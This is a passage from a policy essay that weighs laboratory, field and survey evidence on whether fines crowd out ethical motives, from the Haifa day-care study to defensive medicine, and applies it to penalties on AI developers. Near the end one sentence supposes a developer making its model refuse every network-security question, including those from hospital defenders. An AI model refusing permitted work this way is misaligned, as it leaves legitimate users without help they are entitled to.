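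In a pretest with 100 online participants, two coders read what people had written and scored each kind of thinking from 1 (absent) to 7 (dominant). If the groups were about equal in size, the reported statistics imply that these differences were roughly 0.9 standard deviations for cost-benefit analysis, 0.9 for concern for others and 1.1 for abstractness. Those are large effects for a psychology experiment, but they were measured in what people wrote straight after researchers had put them in a frame, when such effects are about the easiest to find.

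In the last three studies, the researchers manipulated these kinds of thinking directly, and misrepresentation rose or fell depending on the direction of the change. This is encouraging for anyone who runs a company under a penalty regime, because it suggests that a business frame does not determine how people behave. Someone who calls a launch a business decision might still behave better if a colleague made her think about the people it could hurt.

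Rees and colleagues had also expected people in a business frame to think more about themselves, but they dropped this hypothesis after their earliest studies found no support for it. In these experiments, participants thought less about other people but showed no sign of thinking more about their own interests. This complicates the idea that calculative reasoning means counting one's own gains and losses. If the same holds in a company, researchers who listen for selfish talk may miss the change, and would do better to check whether anyone still mentions the victims.

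Together, the two sets of experiments cover both steps of the argument. Tenbrunsel and Messick showed that a weak fine changes how people label a decision, and Rees and colleagues showed that a frame changes how honestly people behave. But Rees and colleagues studied frames, not fines, and lying is a different kind of wrong from polluting. Fines could still reduce cooperation mainly through some other mechanism.

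### What a sanction does to trust

One such route is through people's beliefs about each other. If an industry needs fines, a manager may conclude that the other managers clean their emissions only because they are forced to. In a social dilemma, that belief is a reason to stop cooperating even if her view of right and wrong hasn't changed, since nobody wants to pay to clean their emissions while the rest cheat.

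The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi raised this possibility in the 1980s. According to Weber and colleagues, he had American and Japanese participants contribute to a shared good and found that the Americans cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system. He argued that people in Japan live with so much mutual monitoring that they learn to trust the monitoring instead of each other. His American participants did report more trust in other people, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two countries differ in many ways besides their sanctions.

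Experiments in which researchers control the sanction are more persuasive. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006) reports a series of studies in which sanctions undermined trust, and this loss of trust could make people less cooperative in general. The damage depended on how much people had trusted their fellow group members beforehand, whether they trusted the authority imposing the sanction, and how they regarded authorities generally.

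Some of this work used a "social trilemma", which gives people a cooperative choice, a selfish choice, and a second selfish choice that the sanction does not cover. The researchers found that a sanction could lead people into selfish behaviour they had not considered. Similarly, an AI developer that faces a fine for breaking its own safety framework could write a looser framework.

Mulder and others also tested the effect of removing a sanction in *Undermining Trust and Cooperation* (2006). Participants who had made decisions under a sanction that was then removed trusted their group members less than participants who had never had one. In a further experiment, the sanction also reduced cooperation among people whose trust had been high at the start. Chen, Pillutla and Yao ran two more experiments in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods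 Dilemmas* (2009) and also found that rewards and punishments can reduce people's natural propensity to cooperate.

This is the best laboratory evidence that a penalty's effects can outlast the penalty. It covers a single session, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in an AI company a year after a court struck down a state law. There is some reason to think that norms carry over to new situations, though. In an experiment that Weber and colleagues describe, participants played purchasing agents for two firms that bid for the same truffles. Confederates of the researchers first taught them either to keep prices low together or to compete. When participants were then put into new pairs, two people who had both learned to cooperate kept cooperating, and mixed pairs settled on cooperation more often than on competition. When the researchers later changed the payoffs, a strong financial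 incentive to compete changed the established norms the most.

If penalties damage trust, the danger for AI is mostly in how companies deal with each other. Developers that might have waited for each other would each assume that the others are doing only the legal minimum, though each company could still discuss the ethics of a release internally.

### Sanctions that strengthen moral judgement

Chui and Grieder object that the two-step model treats a sanction as a purely economic signal. They think people can also learn from a sanction that an organisation considers an act wrong, and that few of its members do it.

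To test this, they designed a game with three roles. An actor can gain by harming a recipient, the recipient can report it, and an observer can help the recipient. The researchers varied how well investigations detected wrongdoing. When detection was better, participants judged the harmful act more unethical and less typical, and these judgements statistically accounted for at least part of the effect of detection on how often actors did harm. So people behaved better partly because they thought worse of the behaviour, which is crowding in.

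The severity of a penalty can have a similar effect. Mulder, Verboon and De Cremer (2009), in *Sanctions and Moral Judgments*, found that people condemned rule-breaking more strongly when the sanction was large than when it was small, but only if they trusted the authorities. AI engineers may likewise be more likely to read a heavy fine as a sign that the matter is serious if they think legislators understand the technology.

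These findings conflict with Tenbrunsel and Messick's less than they seem to. Chui and Grieder compared stronger sanctions with weaker ones, while the surprising result of 1999 came from comparing a weak sanction with none. The accounts make different predictions about only one of these steps:

| Account | From no sanction to a weak one | From a weak sanction to a strong one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple deterrence | Slightly more cooperation | More cooperation |
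| Tenbrunsel and Messick: the sanction signals a business decision | Less cooperation | More cooperation |
| Chui and Grieder: the sanction signals how wrong the act is | No drop expected | More cooperation |

Chui and Grieder reason that an organisation with a weak sanction system, or none, appears to tolerate wrongdoing. If so, adding a weak system should do no harm. Tenbrunsel and Messick found that it does, so the moral-signal account is incomplete. It could explain their finding if people draw a conclusion from a weak penalty but not from the absence of one. A manager who hears that inspectors will catch one cheat in twenty might well decide that nobody is very worried about the fumes. She would then pollute because the matter seemed minor, and call it a business decision afterwards.

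Under both explanations, weak sanctions are the risky ones. A stronger sanction can undo some or all of the harm, either by changing how people calculate their gains and losses or by changing what they think of the act.

### Fault, and who bears the penalty

*How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016), a doctoral dissertation in accounting, tested two features of sanctions other than their strength. From 2012 to 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled about 90% of its enforcement actions without requiring the accused to admit anything. Critics complained that this made a fine just another business cost. Sooy asked whether an admission of fault would make managers see compliance as an ethical choice.

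He adapted the 1999 pollution scenario and added a second one, in which a financial manager decides whether to disclose unfavourable information before a company sells shares to the public. Each of his 480 participants faced one scenario and one kind of sanction. The sanctions varied in whether they included an admission of fault, whether they fell on the manager or the firm, and whether the fine was strong enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule. Participants could violate the rule, comply minimally, which was enough to avoid the sanction, or comply fully, which protected the public better but cost the manager more.

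When the penalty fell on the manager personally, an admission of fault made participants more likely to see the choice as an ethical one, and they complied more often and more fully. When the penalty fell on the firm, participants were more likely to see the choice as ethical than those who faced a personal fine without an admission of fault, and adding an admission had no further effect. Sooy suggests that a penalty on the firm makes managers think of the colleagues they would be hurting.

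This finding is mildly reassuring, because the main fines in the American state AI laws fall on the company. But it may not apply to leading AI developers, because the explanation requires that colleagues suffer, and hardly anyone at such a company would suffer from a $1 million fine.

Sooy also ran a version in which the admission of fault stayed private. People were again more likely to see the choice as ethical, but they did not comply more, so a change of frame does not always change behaviour. Sooy attributes this to people acting on their ethical perceptions more readily when they expect others to find out.

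Another of Sooy's results bears on the worry that penalties lead companies to do only the minimum. Participants who expected a sanction to cost them more money complied more often, but were less likely to comply fully. Those who expected more social harm from it, such as a damaged reputation, were more likely both to comply and to comply fully. These are only correlations, since Sooy did not assign people's expectations.

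All of his main groups faced some sanction, so the experiment can't show whether a sanction is better than none. It extends the 1999 studies but doesn't repeat their central comparison.

### The average effect

Across the literature, punishment usually increases cooperation. Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 effect sizes from social dilemma experiments in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011). The average effect of punishment was 0.70 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who faces punishment cooperates more than about 76% of the people who don't. The average effect of rewards was 0.51 standard deviations, which was not statistically different from the effect of punishment.

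*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012), surveys fifty experiments and finds that incentives commonly crowd out social preferences and less often crowd them in.

Both reviews can be right, because they measure success differently. Balliet and colleagues asked whether people cooperate more with an incentive than without one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes asked whether the incentive achieves as much as it would if people's moral and social motives stayed the same. In the previous section's example, a $40 million fine raised a company's total restraint from $50 million to $55 million, even though it cut moral reluctance by $15 million. Balliet and colleagues would count the fine as a success, while Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would count its effect as crowding out.

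The average of 0.70 also covers many experiments in which the other players do the punishing, which is very different from a regulator enforcing a statute. In most of these experiments, researchers recorded what people contributed while the punishment was in force but didn't ask what kind of decision they thought they were making. So the meta-analysis is good evidence against a general claim that penalties backfire, but much weaker evidence about decision frames.

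### From the laboratory to a release decision

The starting point of these experiments is a more serious problem here than the usual complaints about student participants and small stakes. Tenbrunsel and Messick found that cooperation dropped when they introduced a weak sanction where there had been none. AI developers already faced a potentially much larger penalty than the fine in California's SB 53, because victims could sue for negligence long before the law passed. None of these experiments tests the effect of adding a small fine to existing liability. Developers may already have been treating safety partly as a legal cost, which would leave less ethical reasoning for the fine to displace.

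The usual criticisms of laboratory experiments partly apply to Sooy's. The participants were not typical students, since they had almost 14 years of work experience on average and two-thirds had supervised other people. But each received $1 for a session that lasted 27.5 minutes on average, and the profits and bonuses they gave up were imaginary, so doing the right thing was easy. Experiments like this may therefore overstate how ethically people behave without a sanction, and so overstate how much ethical behavior a sanction can crowd out. Chui and Grieder avoided this problem by giving decisions in their game real consequences.

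Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, defend laboratory work by citing a comparison of laboratory and field studies that found effects of similar kind and size in several areas of research. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses experiments altogether, but it doesn't establish that the effect of sanctions on decision frames would also occur in a company.

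Discussion among colleagues might keep a penalty from turning a safety decision into a calculation. Kopelman and colleagues report that groups whose members can talk to each other consistently cooperate more than groups whose members can't. People argue about a release for weeks, and a researcher who keeps bringing up the risk to hospitals could keep the group thinking about the ethical question. A lawyer who keeps bringing up the company's exposure could have the opposite effect. Professional roles may matter as much as talk, but Weber and colleagues knew of no social dilemma experiments that had seriously examined how such roles influence choice. A company lawyer probably thinks about liability with or without a fine, so a fine seems more likely to change how an engineer who had never thought about penalties frames the decision.

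The harm from an unsafe AI release is also less direct than toxic fumes from a company's own chimney, at least when a criminal has to misuse the model first. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe an experiment about a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill, or sold the rights to a smaller firm that raised it to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly when it had raised the price itself, even though patients paid more in the other version. People who read both versions judged it more harshly for selling the rights. The participants were judging someone else's conduct, but if developers are as lenient with themselves about indirect harm, they may barely see a release as an ethical decision even before any penalty is introduced.

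Participants in the pollution studies knew their chance of getting caught. An AI developer can only guess at its chance of being sued or fined, and it has to guess again with every model. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue that people accept serious infractions more readily when they develop in small steps. A developer could shorten its testing by a few days at each release, and an experiment in which each person decides only once would not show this gradual change.

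## Field experiments with fines

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire outside the laboratory comes from parents picking up their children late from day care. Parents decide every working day whether to be on time, a fine takes real money from those who are late, and researchers can track for months whether behaviour changes.

### Ten day-care centres in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. All closed at four o'clock. The contract parents signed stated the closing time but no consequence for missing it, and when a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child.

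For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, posted a notice announcing a fine. Parents who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. After twelve weeks the centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

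These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week, worked out from the published counts:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First four weeks of the fine (5–8) | Rest of the fine (9–16) | After the fine (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Over the whole twelve weeks, the fined centres averaged 16.4 late pick-ups each per week, about twice as many as before. They had about 34 children each and opened five days a week, so the share of pick-ups that were late rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten.

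Ten centres is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Lateness rose more in each of the six fined centres than in any of the other four. There are 210 ways to choose six centres out of ten, so if the fine had no effect, the probability of this split would have been 1 in 210.

### A price, or a limit to the punishment

Gneezy and Rustichini counted arrivals but did not measure what parents were thinking. They offer two main explanations and conclude that their data cannot rule out either.

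"A Fine Is a Price" takes its title from its most famous explanation for why more parents came late after daycares introduced a fine. Before the fine, parents may have thought the teacher who waited was doing them a favour, and that it was wrong to take advantage of her. Afterwards, they may have seen her waiting as a service that cost 10 shekels, and felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. The fine was easy to see as a price because it was close to the going rate for childcare. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

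The other explanation is that parents took the small fine to be the worst the centre would do. Before it was announced, they didn't know what would happen to someone who was late too often, and the centre might have refused to keep the child. After the announcement, lateness rose gradually over three or four weeks, as one would expect if parents were testing whether anything else would follow.

A stripped-down version of the argument shows how close the two explanations are. Suppose that being late is worth *v* to a parent. If only fear holds her back, she is late when

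*v* > *q* × *K*,

where *K* is what it would cost her to lose the place and *q* is the chance she gives it. A fine of *f* persuades her that she won't lose the place, so now she is late when *v* > *f*. With invented figures, a 2% risk of a loss worth 1,000 shekels comes to 20 shekels, and a fine of 10 is a relief. On the price explanation, she starts out being late only when *v* is greater than *m*, her reluctance to impose on the teacher, and the fine replaces *m* with *f*.

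Under both explanations, a weaker restraint replaces a stronger one and lateness rises. But only the price explanation involves a change from ethical to calculative reasoning. Under the information explanation, parents who feared losing their child's place were already calculating, and they learned from the fine that the penalty was milder than they had thought. If that explanation is right, crowding out did not occur in the study most famous as an example of it.

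Parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, which slightly favours the information explanation. Parents who have learned that the centre is lenient have no reason to forget it when the fine ends. The price explanation fits less well, because a teacher who waits for free is once again doing a favour, so parents should have become more punctual again. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that using three norms to explain three facts may not look ideal.

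They also mention a third possibility. A teacher already waiting for four children loses almost nothing by waiting for a fifth, so once lateness became common, even a considerate parent could tell herself she was doing little harm.

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) provides better evidence for the price explanation. The experimenters paid participants in advance to do a task that took real effort. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants owed nothing for breaking it, some owed the partner a small fine, and some owed the partner a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, because people who generally cared about others' payoffs performed worse when there was a fine, while more selfish people performed better.

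In a fourth group the fine went to the experimenter, so participants could not think of it as a deal with their partner. Those who cared about others now kept the agreement more often. Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence that a fine does harm when people see it as a price. The result is good evidence that the recipient of the fine matters, but weaker evidence about the decision frame. Participants could also have felt that paying the partner made up for the extra work, in which case they were still thinking about what they owed the partner.

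### The second day-care study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein didn't believe the Haifa experiment went as described. *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. The 1-in-210 calculation does not address his doubts, because it assumes that the counts are right.

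*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested, including getting the managers' consent for him to phone them. There were again ten centres, observed over eighteen weeks. Six of them fined late parents 10 shekels, starting in the fourth or fifth week and ending after the fifteenth. Lateness rose in the fined centres and stayed flat in the others. One of the economists also asked some randomly chosen parents whether they had really had to pay, and they confirmed that they had.

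When the fine ended, lateness rose further, this time by a statistically significant amount. Ordinary deterrence predicts this rise once parents have settled into a new view of lateness, whatever that view is, because a late pick-up had cost 10 shekels and now cost nothing. So the fine may have deterred parents a little while it was in force, but its introduction may also have had another effect that increased lateness by more.

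The new study also had records for each family, and the families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness the most. This fits the information explanation fairly well, because these families had the most to fear from an unspecified punishment. However, they may also have been the families with the most awkward working hours.

The second study makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke or a clerical error. However, it was a brief report by the same two economists, and it used the same kind of centre and the same fine.

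### A French city where the fine worked

Asnières-sur-Seine, a city near Paris, began fining parents in January 2013 for picking up their children late from its 32 after-school centres, which close at half past six. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

The 2012 figure is an extrapolation, because only eleven centres had complete records for that year. In those eleven, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, a similar proportion. But lateness rose at three of the eleven centres, and at one of them it more than doubled.

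The city had no comparison group, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Haifa experiment. The council acted because lateness had come to seem a problem, and if 2012 was an unusually bad year, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. But record-keeping in 2012 was patchy, and if staff failed to record some late parents that year, the true fall was larger.

The two schemes differed in almost every respect:

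| | Haifa | Asnières-sur-Seine |
|---|---|---|
| How the fine came about | A notice on the board | A year of meetings between parents, staff, councillors and officials, then a council vote of 34 to 3 |
| Reason given to parents | Some parents had been coming late | Lateness disrupted the lives of staff, who had families too |
| Amount | 10 shekels per child, however long the delay | €1 to €10 for every quarter of an hour begun, depending on family income |
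| First offence | Fined from ten minutes | Free up to fifteen minutes, but charged later if there was a second |
| Anything worse | Nothing announced | Possible exclusion of the child, on conditions the city left open |
| Late pick-ups before the fine | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 160 |

Deschamps and Pénin credit the consultation, the stated reason and the structure of the penalty, and think the scheme may even have strengthened the norm of punctuality. But they say they cannot separate the effects, because the city introduced everything at once. The result is also hard to interpret because nearly all parents in Asnières were already punctual, as the last row of the table shows, so the fine fell on a small minority whom the mayor described as habitual offenders. These parents may have had little moral reluctance to be late that a fine could weaken, in which case fining them could only help.

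No one measured parents' reasoning in Asnières either. Some may have started to think of lateness as an expense and decided they couldn't afford it.

### Asking people instead of watching them

In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the Haifa result with surveys. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a written scenario based on the day-care study. The scenario included one of two fines or an appeal to social norms, and participants said how they would behave. A second survey did the same for reporting income to the tax authorities, because Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested that tougher enforcement might backfire there too.

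In both surveys, the fines reduced the bad behaviour, and participants expected others to respond the same way. Metcalf and colleagues also asked about reasons, and found very little sign that fines crowded out social motives. Their questions could detect that kind of change, because participants did react to the appeal to social norms. The fines also did not consistently change people's worries about unspecified consequences in the way the information explanation requires. Once the fine was removed from the scenario, both the intended behaviour and the reasons returned to what they had been before.

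This is evidence against the idea that any mention of a fine changes how people see a choice, especially that it does so lastingly. It is much weaker evidence about whether the Haifa parents behaved as the records show. Those parents learned over weeks that nothing else would happen to them, and a questionnaire can't reproduce that experience. People may also be poor judges of how they would respond. Most would predict that a fine reduces lateness, as economists did before 2000, and a survey about an imaginary day care partly measures that prediction.

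### What makes a fine look like a price

Four features of a fine seem to affect whether people treat it as a price: its size, whether it escalates, the reason given for it, and whether a worse consequence could follow. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The Haifa fine was about the price of half an hour of babysitting, whereas the working group in Asnières aimed to charge a middle-income family more than a nanny would. Gneezy and Rustichini think a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They mention that American day-care centres with steep charges seem to have few late parents, but they call this casual observation.

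Gneezy and Rustichini's best experimental evidence on the size of incentives concerns rewards. They gave people 50 questions from an intelligence test, and those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were offered nothing extra. The same pattern appeared in the pollution experiments for weak sanctions. However, Kornhauser and colleagues found no difference in average performance between a small fine and a proportionate one. Researchers have tested size more than most of the other features, but nobody has varied the size of a fine at a real day-care centre and published the result alongside the Haifa data.

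In Haifa, the fine was the same whether a parent was ten minutes late or thirty. In Asnières, it rose with each further quarter of an hour, and the share of late pick-ups that ran over fifteen minutes fell from 51% to 40%. The Asnières fine also rose with income. Dari-Mattiacci et al. (2025), who study income-based fines around the world, point out that a fixed fine deters wealthier people less.

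Escalation probably did not stop French parents from seeing the fine as a price, though. The city charged by the quarter of an hour, much as a babysitter would, and set the fine using the same income bands as its ordinary fees. By Cooter's test, in which a price varies with the harm, the French fine was more of a price than the Israeli one. Escalation probably worked by making lateness expensive, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

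The stated reason for a fine can affect how well it deters people. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) tested this directly in *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively*. They told people who had signed up for an experiment that they would have to pay a fine if they came late. They described the fine as either a punishment or compensation, and said they would collect it either in public or in private. Participants were more punctual than people who faced no fine only when the fine was described as a punishment or when they expected to pay it publicly. A follow-up with written scenarios suggested that the punitive wording worked better because it did less than the compensatory wording to weaken people's sense that lateness was wrong.

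Fines may be a poor way to express that an act is wrong. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) compared fines with non-monetary punishment in the laboratory, and their results fit the idea that fines convey less moral condemnation.

Asnières worded its letter to parents with some care, mentioning the cost to the city but putting more weight on the staff's family lives. A councillor wrote that the aim was to remind persistent latecomers of their responsibility. Only two people complained in writing. It is unclear whether the wording or the consultation mattered more.

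If the Haifa parents came late more often because the fine showed them the worst that could happen, a threat of exclusion should have prevented the increase. Asnières made such a threat but left the conditions vague, and had not carried it out by the time Deschamps and Pénin wrote. They argue that the threat kept parents unsure what would happen if they were persistently late. This explanation rests on a comparison of two places that differed in many other ways, and the survey by Metcalf and colleagues does not support it. A day-care centre could easily test it by announcing the same fine with and without the threat.

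### From a late parent to a release decision

The American state fines for AI developers resemble a price in some ways. They are tiny relative to a leading developer's revenue, and California's does not rise for a repeat violation. The European fine, whose ceiling depends on turnover, is closer to the income-based French one. But all of these fines punish a breach of duty, as did the kind of fine that worked in the lateness experiment. Compensation under strict liability is closer to the kind that did not work.

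A developer that pays a $1 million fine can still face something worse, a negligence suit. The Haifa parents concluded from the announcement of a small fine that nothing else would follow, but a company lawyer would not draw that conclusion. The laws could still have a weaker version of the effect. Before they passed, a developer could not know how a state would react to a reckless release. A published maximum of $1 million might reassure it about the state's reaction, though not about lawsuits, and legislators could raise the maximum after a disaster.

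Picking up a child late from daycare is a very different decision from releasing an AI model. A late parent pays the fine herself, knows the centre will notice, and has to face the teacher. When a company releases a model, any fine falls on the company and may never be imposed, and the people making the decision don't know those at risk. Having to face a tired teacher probably restrains people more than the thought of harming strangers. If so, release decisions may have less of this restraint to lose, and what restraint there is may depend more on people's principles.

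AI developers also make release decisions much less often than parents pick up their children. Lateness in Haifa settled at its new level after three or four weeks, or fifteen to twenty pick-ups per family. A developer with five major releases a year would need three or four years to make as many decisions, and by then its staff, its rivals and the law would all have changed. If lateness rose in Haifa because parents gradually tested the limits, a similar effect in an AI company could take too long to appear for anyone to trace it to a fine.

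A law may also carry a moral message that a notice on a day-care centre's board does not. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) presented about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China with actions on either side of a legal threshold, and found that laws can change what people consider socially acceptable. This finding supports crowding in, at least among individuals.

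Most companies may already treat penalties as prices. Thomas and Diamantis (2022), two scholars of corporate crime, write that corporations see even criminal sanctions as "mere costs of doing business", but they do not test this claim.

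## Surveys and enforcement records from regulated industries

If companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business, as Thomas and Diamantis claim, their managers should break a rule whenever the expected penalty is low enough, whatever they think of the rule. Researchers have tested this by asking managers what they would do in a hypothetical case, and by comparing companies' records of pollution, injuries or violations with and without pressure from an authority. Only the surveys give any of the managers' reasons, but they report what managers intend to do, not what their companies did.

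### Managers and hypothetical crimes

In a vignette survey, researchers describe a manager who breaks the law to help the company and ask respondents how likely they would be to do the same. They randomly vary details, such as whether a superior gave the order. Then they ask what consequences respondents would expect, such as an arrest, a lawsuit or the loss of a job.

The criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson published a survey of this kind in 1996. It covered four types of corporate crime and asked how morally wrong each act was. When people thought an act seriously wrong, what they stood to gain or lose by it made almost no difference to what they said they would do. People with weaker objections were less willing to offend if they expected legal penalties, or informal ones such as losing the respect of others. Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do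 the Right Thing*, suggest that people with strong moral beliefs may never contemplate the act, and so never weigh its penalties.

At first sight this is good news for legislators, because a fine would restrain people without scruples and leave everyone else as they were. But the finding doesn't rule out crowding out. Suppose that a manager's willingness to offend is

*W* = *a* − *b* × *s* − *c* × *m* + *k* × *s* × *m*,

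where *s* is the penalty she expects, *m* is her moral reluctance, and the other letters are positive constants. A slightly higher penalty then changes her willingness by −*b* + *k* × *m* for each unit, provided that *m* stays the same. The more reluctant she is, the closer this gets to zero, which is roughly the pattern that Paternoster and Simpson found. Crowding out is about whether *m* does stay the same. To measure that, they would have had to compare moral views with and without a penalty, and every act in their survey was already a crime.

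Part of the pattern may also arise because someone who already puts her chance of fixing prices at zero cannot lower it further, however frightening the penalty.

Smith and colleagues looked at the link between penalties and moral views more directly. Their respondents, who included managers from a large consumer goods company and business students, considered cases of price-fixing, pollution and bribery, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do Stronger Laws Prevent Corporate Crime?* The threat of legal sanctions had no direct effect on willingness to offend, but it seemed to have an indirect one, through how unethical respondents judged the act to be and what they thought would happen to them if others connected them with it.

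This is crowding in if the threat of punishment made people judge the acts more harshly. But the researchers measured how much punishment people expected rather than assigning it, so people's judgments could instead have shaped their expectations. Someone who finds bribery disgusting may assume that courts punish it severely.

In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) compared the expectations of Australian nursing home chief executives about sanctions with how well their homes complied. Only one of the study's measures of formal sanctions had the expected effect, and Smith and colleagues report that Braithwaite and Makkai called the deterrence model "a stark failure". Deterrence worked no better on executives who said they thought about sanctions more, or on those with a weaker belief in the law.

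That last result is hard to reconcile with Paternoster and Simpson's, though believing that one should obey the law is different from believing that a particular act is wrong. Perhaps people with few scruples say in a survey that penalties would stop them but don't think about penalties at work.

However, weak average effects can hide a threshold. Smith and colleagues describe research on tax compliance by Steven Klepper and Daniel Nagin, who found that fear of criminal prosecution looked irrelevant in a simple test but very powerful once they allowed for a threshold. If AI executives respond to risk similarly, the main state fines may fall below any such threshold, since they are small and carry no risk of prison.

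### Ignoring an order and poisoning a river

*An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) analysed a later survey of 161 more experienced people. They had spent an average of 27 years in business, and most routinely took part in environmental decisions. The survey used two stories, one about a manager who ignores an order from an environmental agency and one about a manager who deliberately releases a toxic substance into a local waterway, exceeding the permitted level by 200%.

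In 82% of cases, respondents saw no chance that they would release the toxin, but they ruled out ignoring the order in only 58%. Respondents were not told whether the order would affect pollution. Most violations of the American state AI laws, such as a missing document or an unreported incident, look more like ignoring the order than releasing the toxin. Developers may therefore start with less moral reluctance to commit them.

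Simpson and colleagues counted people as willing to offend if they admitted at least a 10% chance of acting like the manager. The table shows how the odds of being willing changed with each one-unit rise in what people expected, holding the other factors constant.

| What the respondent expected | Change in the odds of being willing to offend |
|---|---|
| Arrest or a lawsuit against the manager personally | −43% |
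| Loss of respect, job or prospects if the firm found out but the authorities did not | −51% |
| A benefit to the manager's career | +22% |
| A thrill from the act | +76% |

The questions about careers and thrills used a scale from 0 to 10, while each of the two penalty scales combined how likely a consequence was with how bad it would be, so their units differ. As a rough guide, if a person had a 30% chance of being willing, a one-unit rise in expected legal penalties would lower that chance to about 20%, and a one-unit rise in expected informal penalties would instead lower it to about 17%.

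The prospect of career benefit seemed to weaken the effect of informal penalties. Among people who saw no career benefit in the offence, the predicted chance of being willing to commit it fell from 31% to 6% as expected informal penalties went from low to high. Among those who rated the chance of a career benefit at 5 out of 10, it fell only from 47% to 30%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for companies where being first to release a model advances people's careers.

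The researchers also asked about legal penalties against the firm, but they could not separate the effect of these from that of penalties against individuals because the answers about the two were so similar. When they analyzed each kind alone, penalties against individuals had the stronger and more consistent association with staying within the law. The main fines in the state AI laws fall on the firm.

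These results are weaker evidence that managers calculate than they seem. Simpson and colleagues assigned many details at random, including the firm's finances, its ethical culture, whether it held random audits, and whether it had fired people for similar acts. None of these had a significant effect in the full model. The strong associations involved respondents' own beliefs. For example, a manager who would never poison a river may overestimate the chance of arrest because she finds the act shocking.

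One result shows how hard it is to separate the motives. People who thought an act would endanger human life or wildlife were less willing to commit it, as one would expect if they cared about the victims. When the researchers added either kind of expected penalty to the analysis, this effect was no longer significant. (They conclude that it held in every model, which contradicts their own account of the results.) But people also expected more punishment for more dangerous acts, and a regression on 237 answers can't show which of two such closely linked beliefs restrained them. The result therefore doesn't establish that managers care about danger only because it gets them punished.

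The respondents were also an unusual group. Of 48 manufacturers that the researchers approached, three agreed to circulate the survey, and one later withdrew. The researchers then wrote to environmental decision-makers elsewhere. About 5,900 letters arrived, 717 people logged in, and 91 were included in the analysis, many of them from very small organisations. Expected legal penalties mattered most among the manufacturers' staff, and informal ones mattered most in the other group.

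Another problem with asking people to rate their chance of arrest is that the question makes them think about arrest. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, a study based on open-ended interviews, managers generally did not think in terms of deterrence when they made ethical choices at work. When they did think of legal penalties, it was for offences such as embezzlement, bribery and theft by employees, not for crimes that benefit the company.

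The interviews are evidence against a strong version of the crowding-out hypothesis. These managers had worked for years under laws with penalties, and the penalties had not come to dominate their thinking. But this doesn't show that they were thinking ethically. The study also describes many decisions in organisations as irrational, and a manager who just follows routine isn't thinking about the fine or the victims.

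### Doctors who expect to be sued

Doctors resemble AI researchers more closely than factory managers do. They have specialised knowledge that their employers lack, and strong professional norms about what they owe to the people they could harm. American doctors also work under the constant threat of lawsuits, so medicine is a good place to study whether liability can turn experts' ethical decisions into calculative ones.

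In 2005, David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties where lawsuits are common. About two-thirds of those who received it replied, 824 in all. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, which means giving or withholding care mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Many ordered extra tests or referred patients to other doctors. Among those who gave their most recent example, 43% described a scan or other imaging that the patient did not need.

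In the previous three years, 42% of the doctors had also restricted their practice to avoid risk, for instance by giving up procedures that often lead to complications or by turning away patients with complex problems. An AI developer could similarly make its model refuse every question about network security, including those from people who protect hospital networks.

The Pennsylvania doctors surveyed said that penalties affect their decisions. The survey is still weak evidence that penalties crowd out ethical motives, because it has no comparison group of doctors who faced no lawsuits. A doctor can order one scan to protect herself from a lawsuit and make the rest of that day's decisions solely for her patients' benefit. Pennsylvania's doctors were also angry about the cost of malpractice insurance at the time, and some may have exaggerated in the hope of legal reform.

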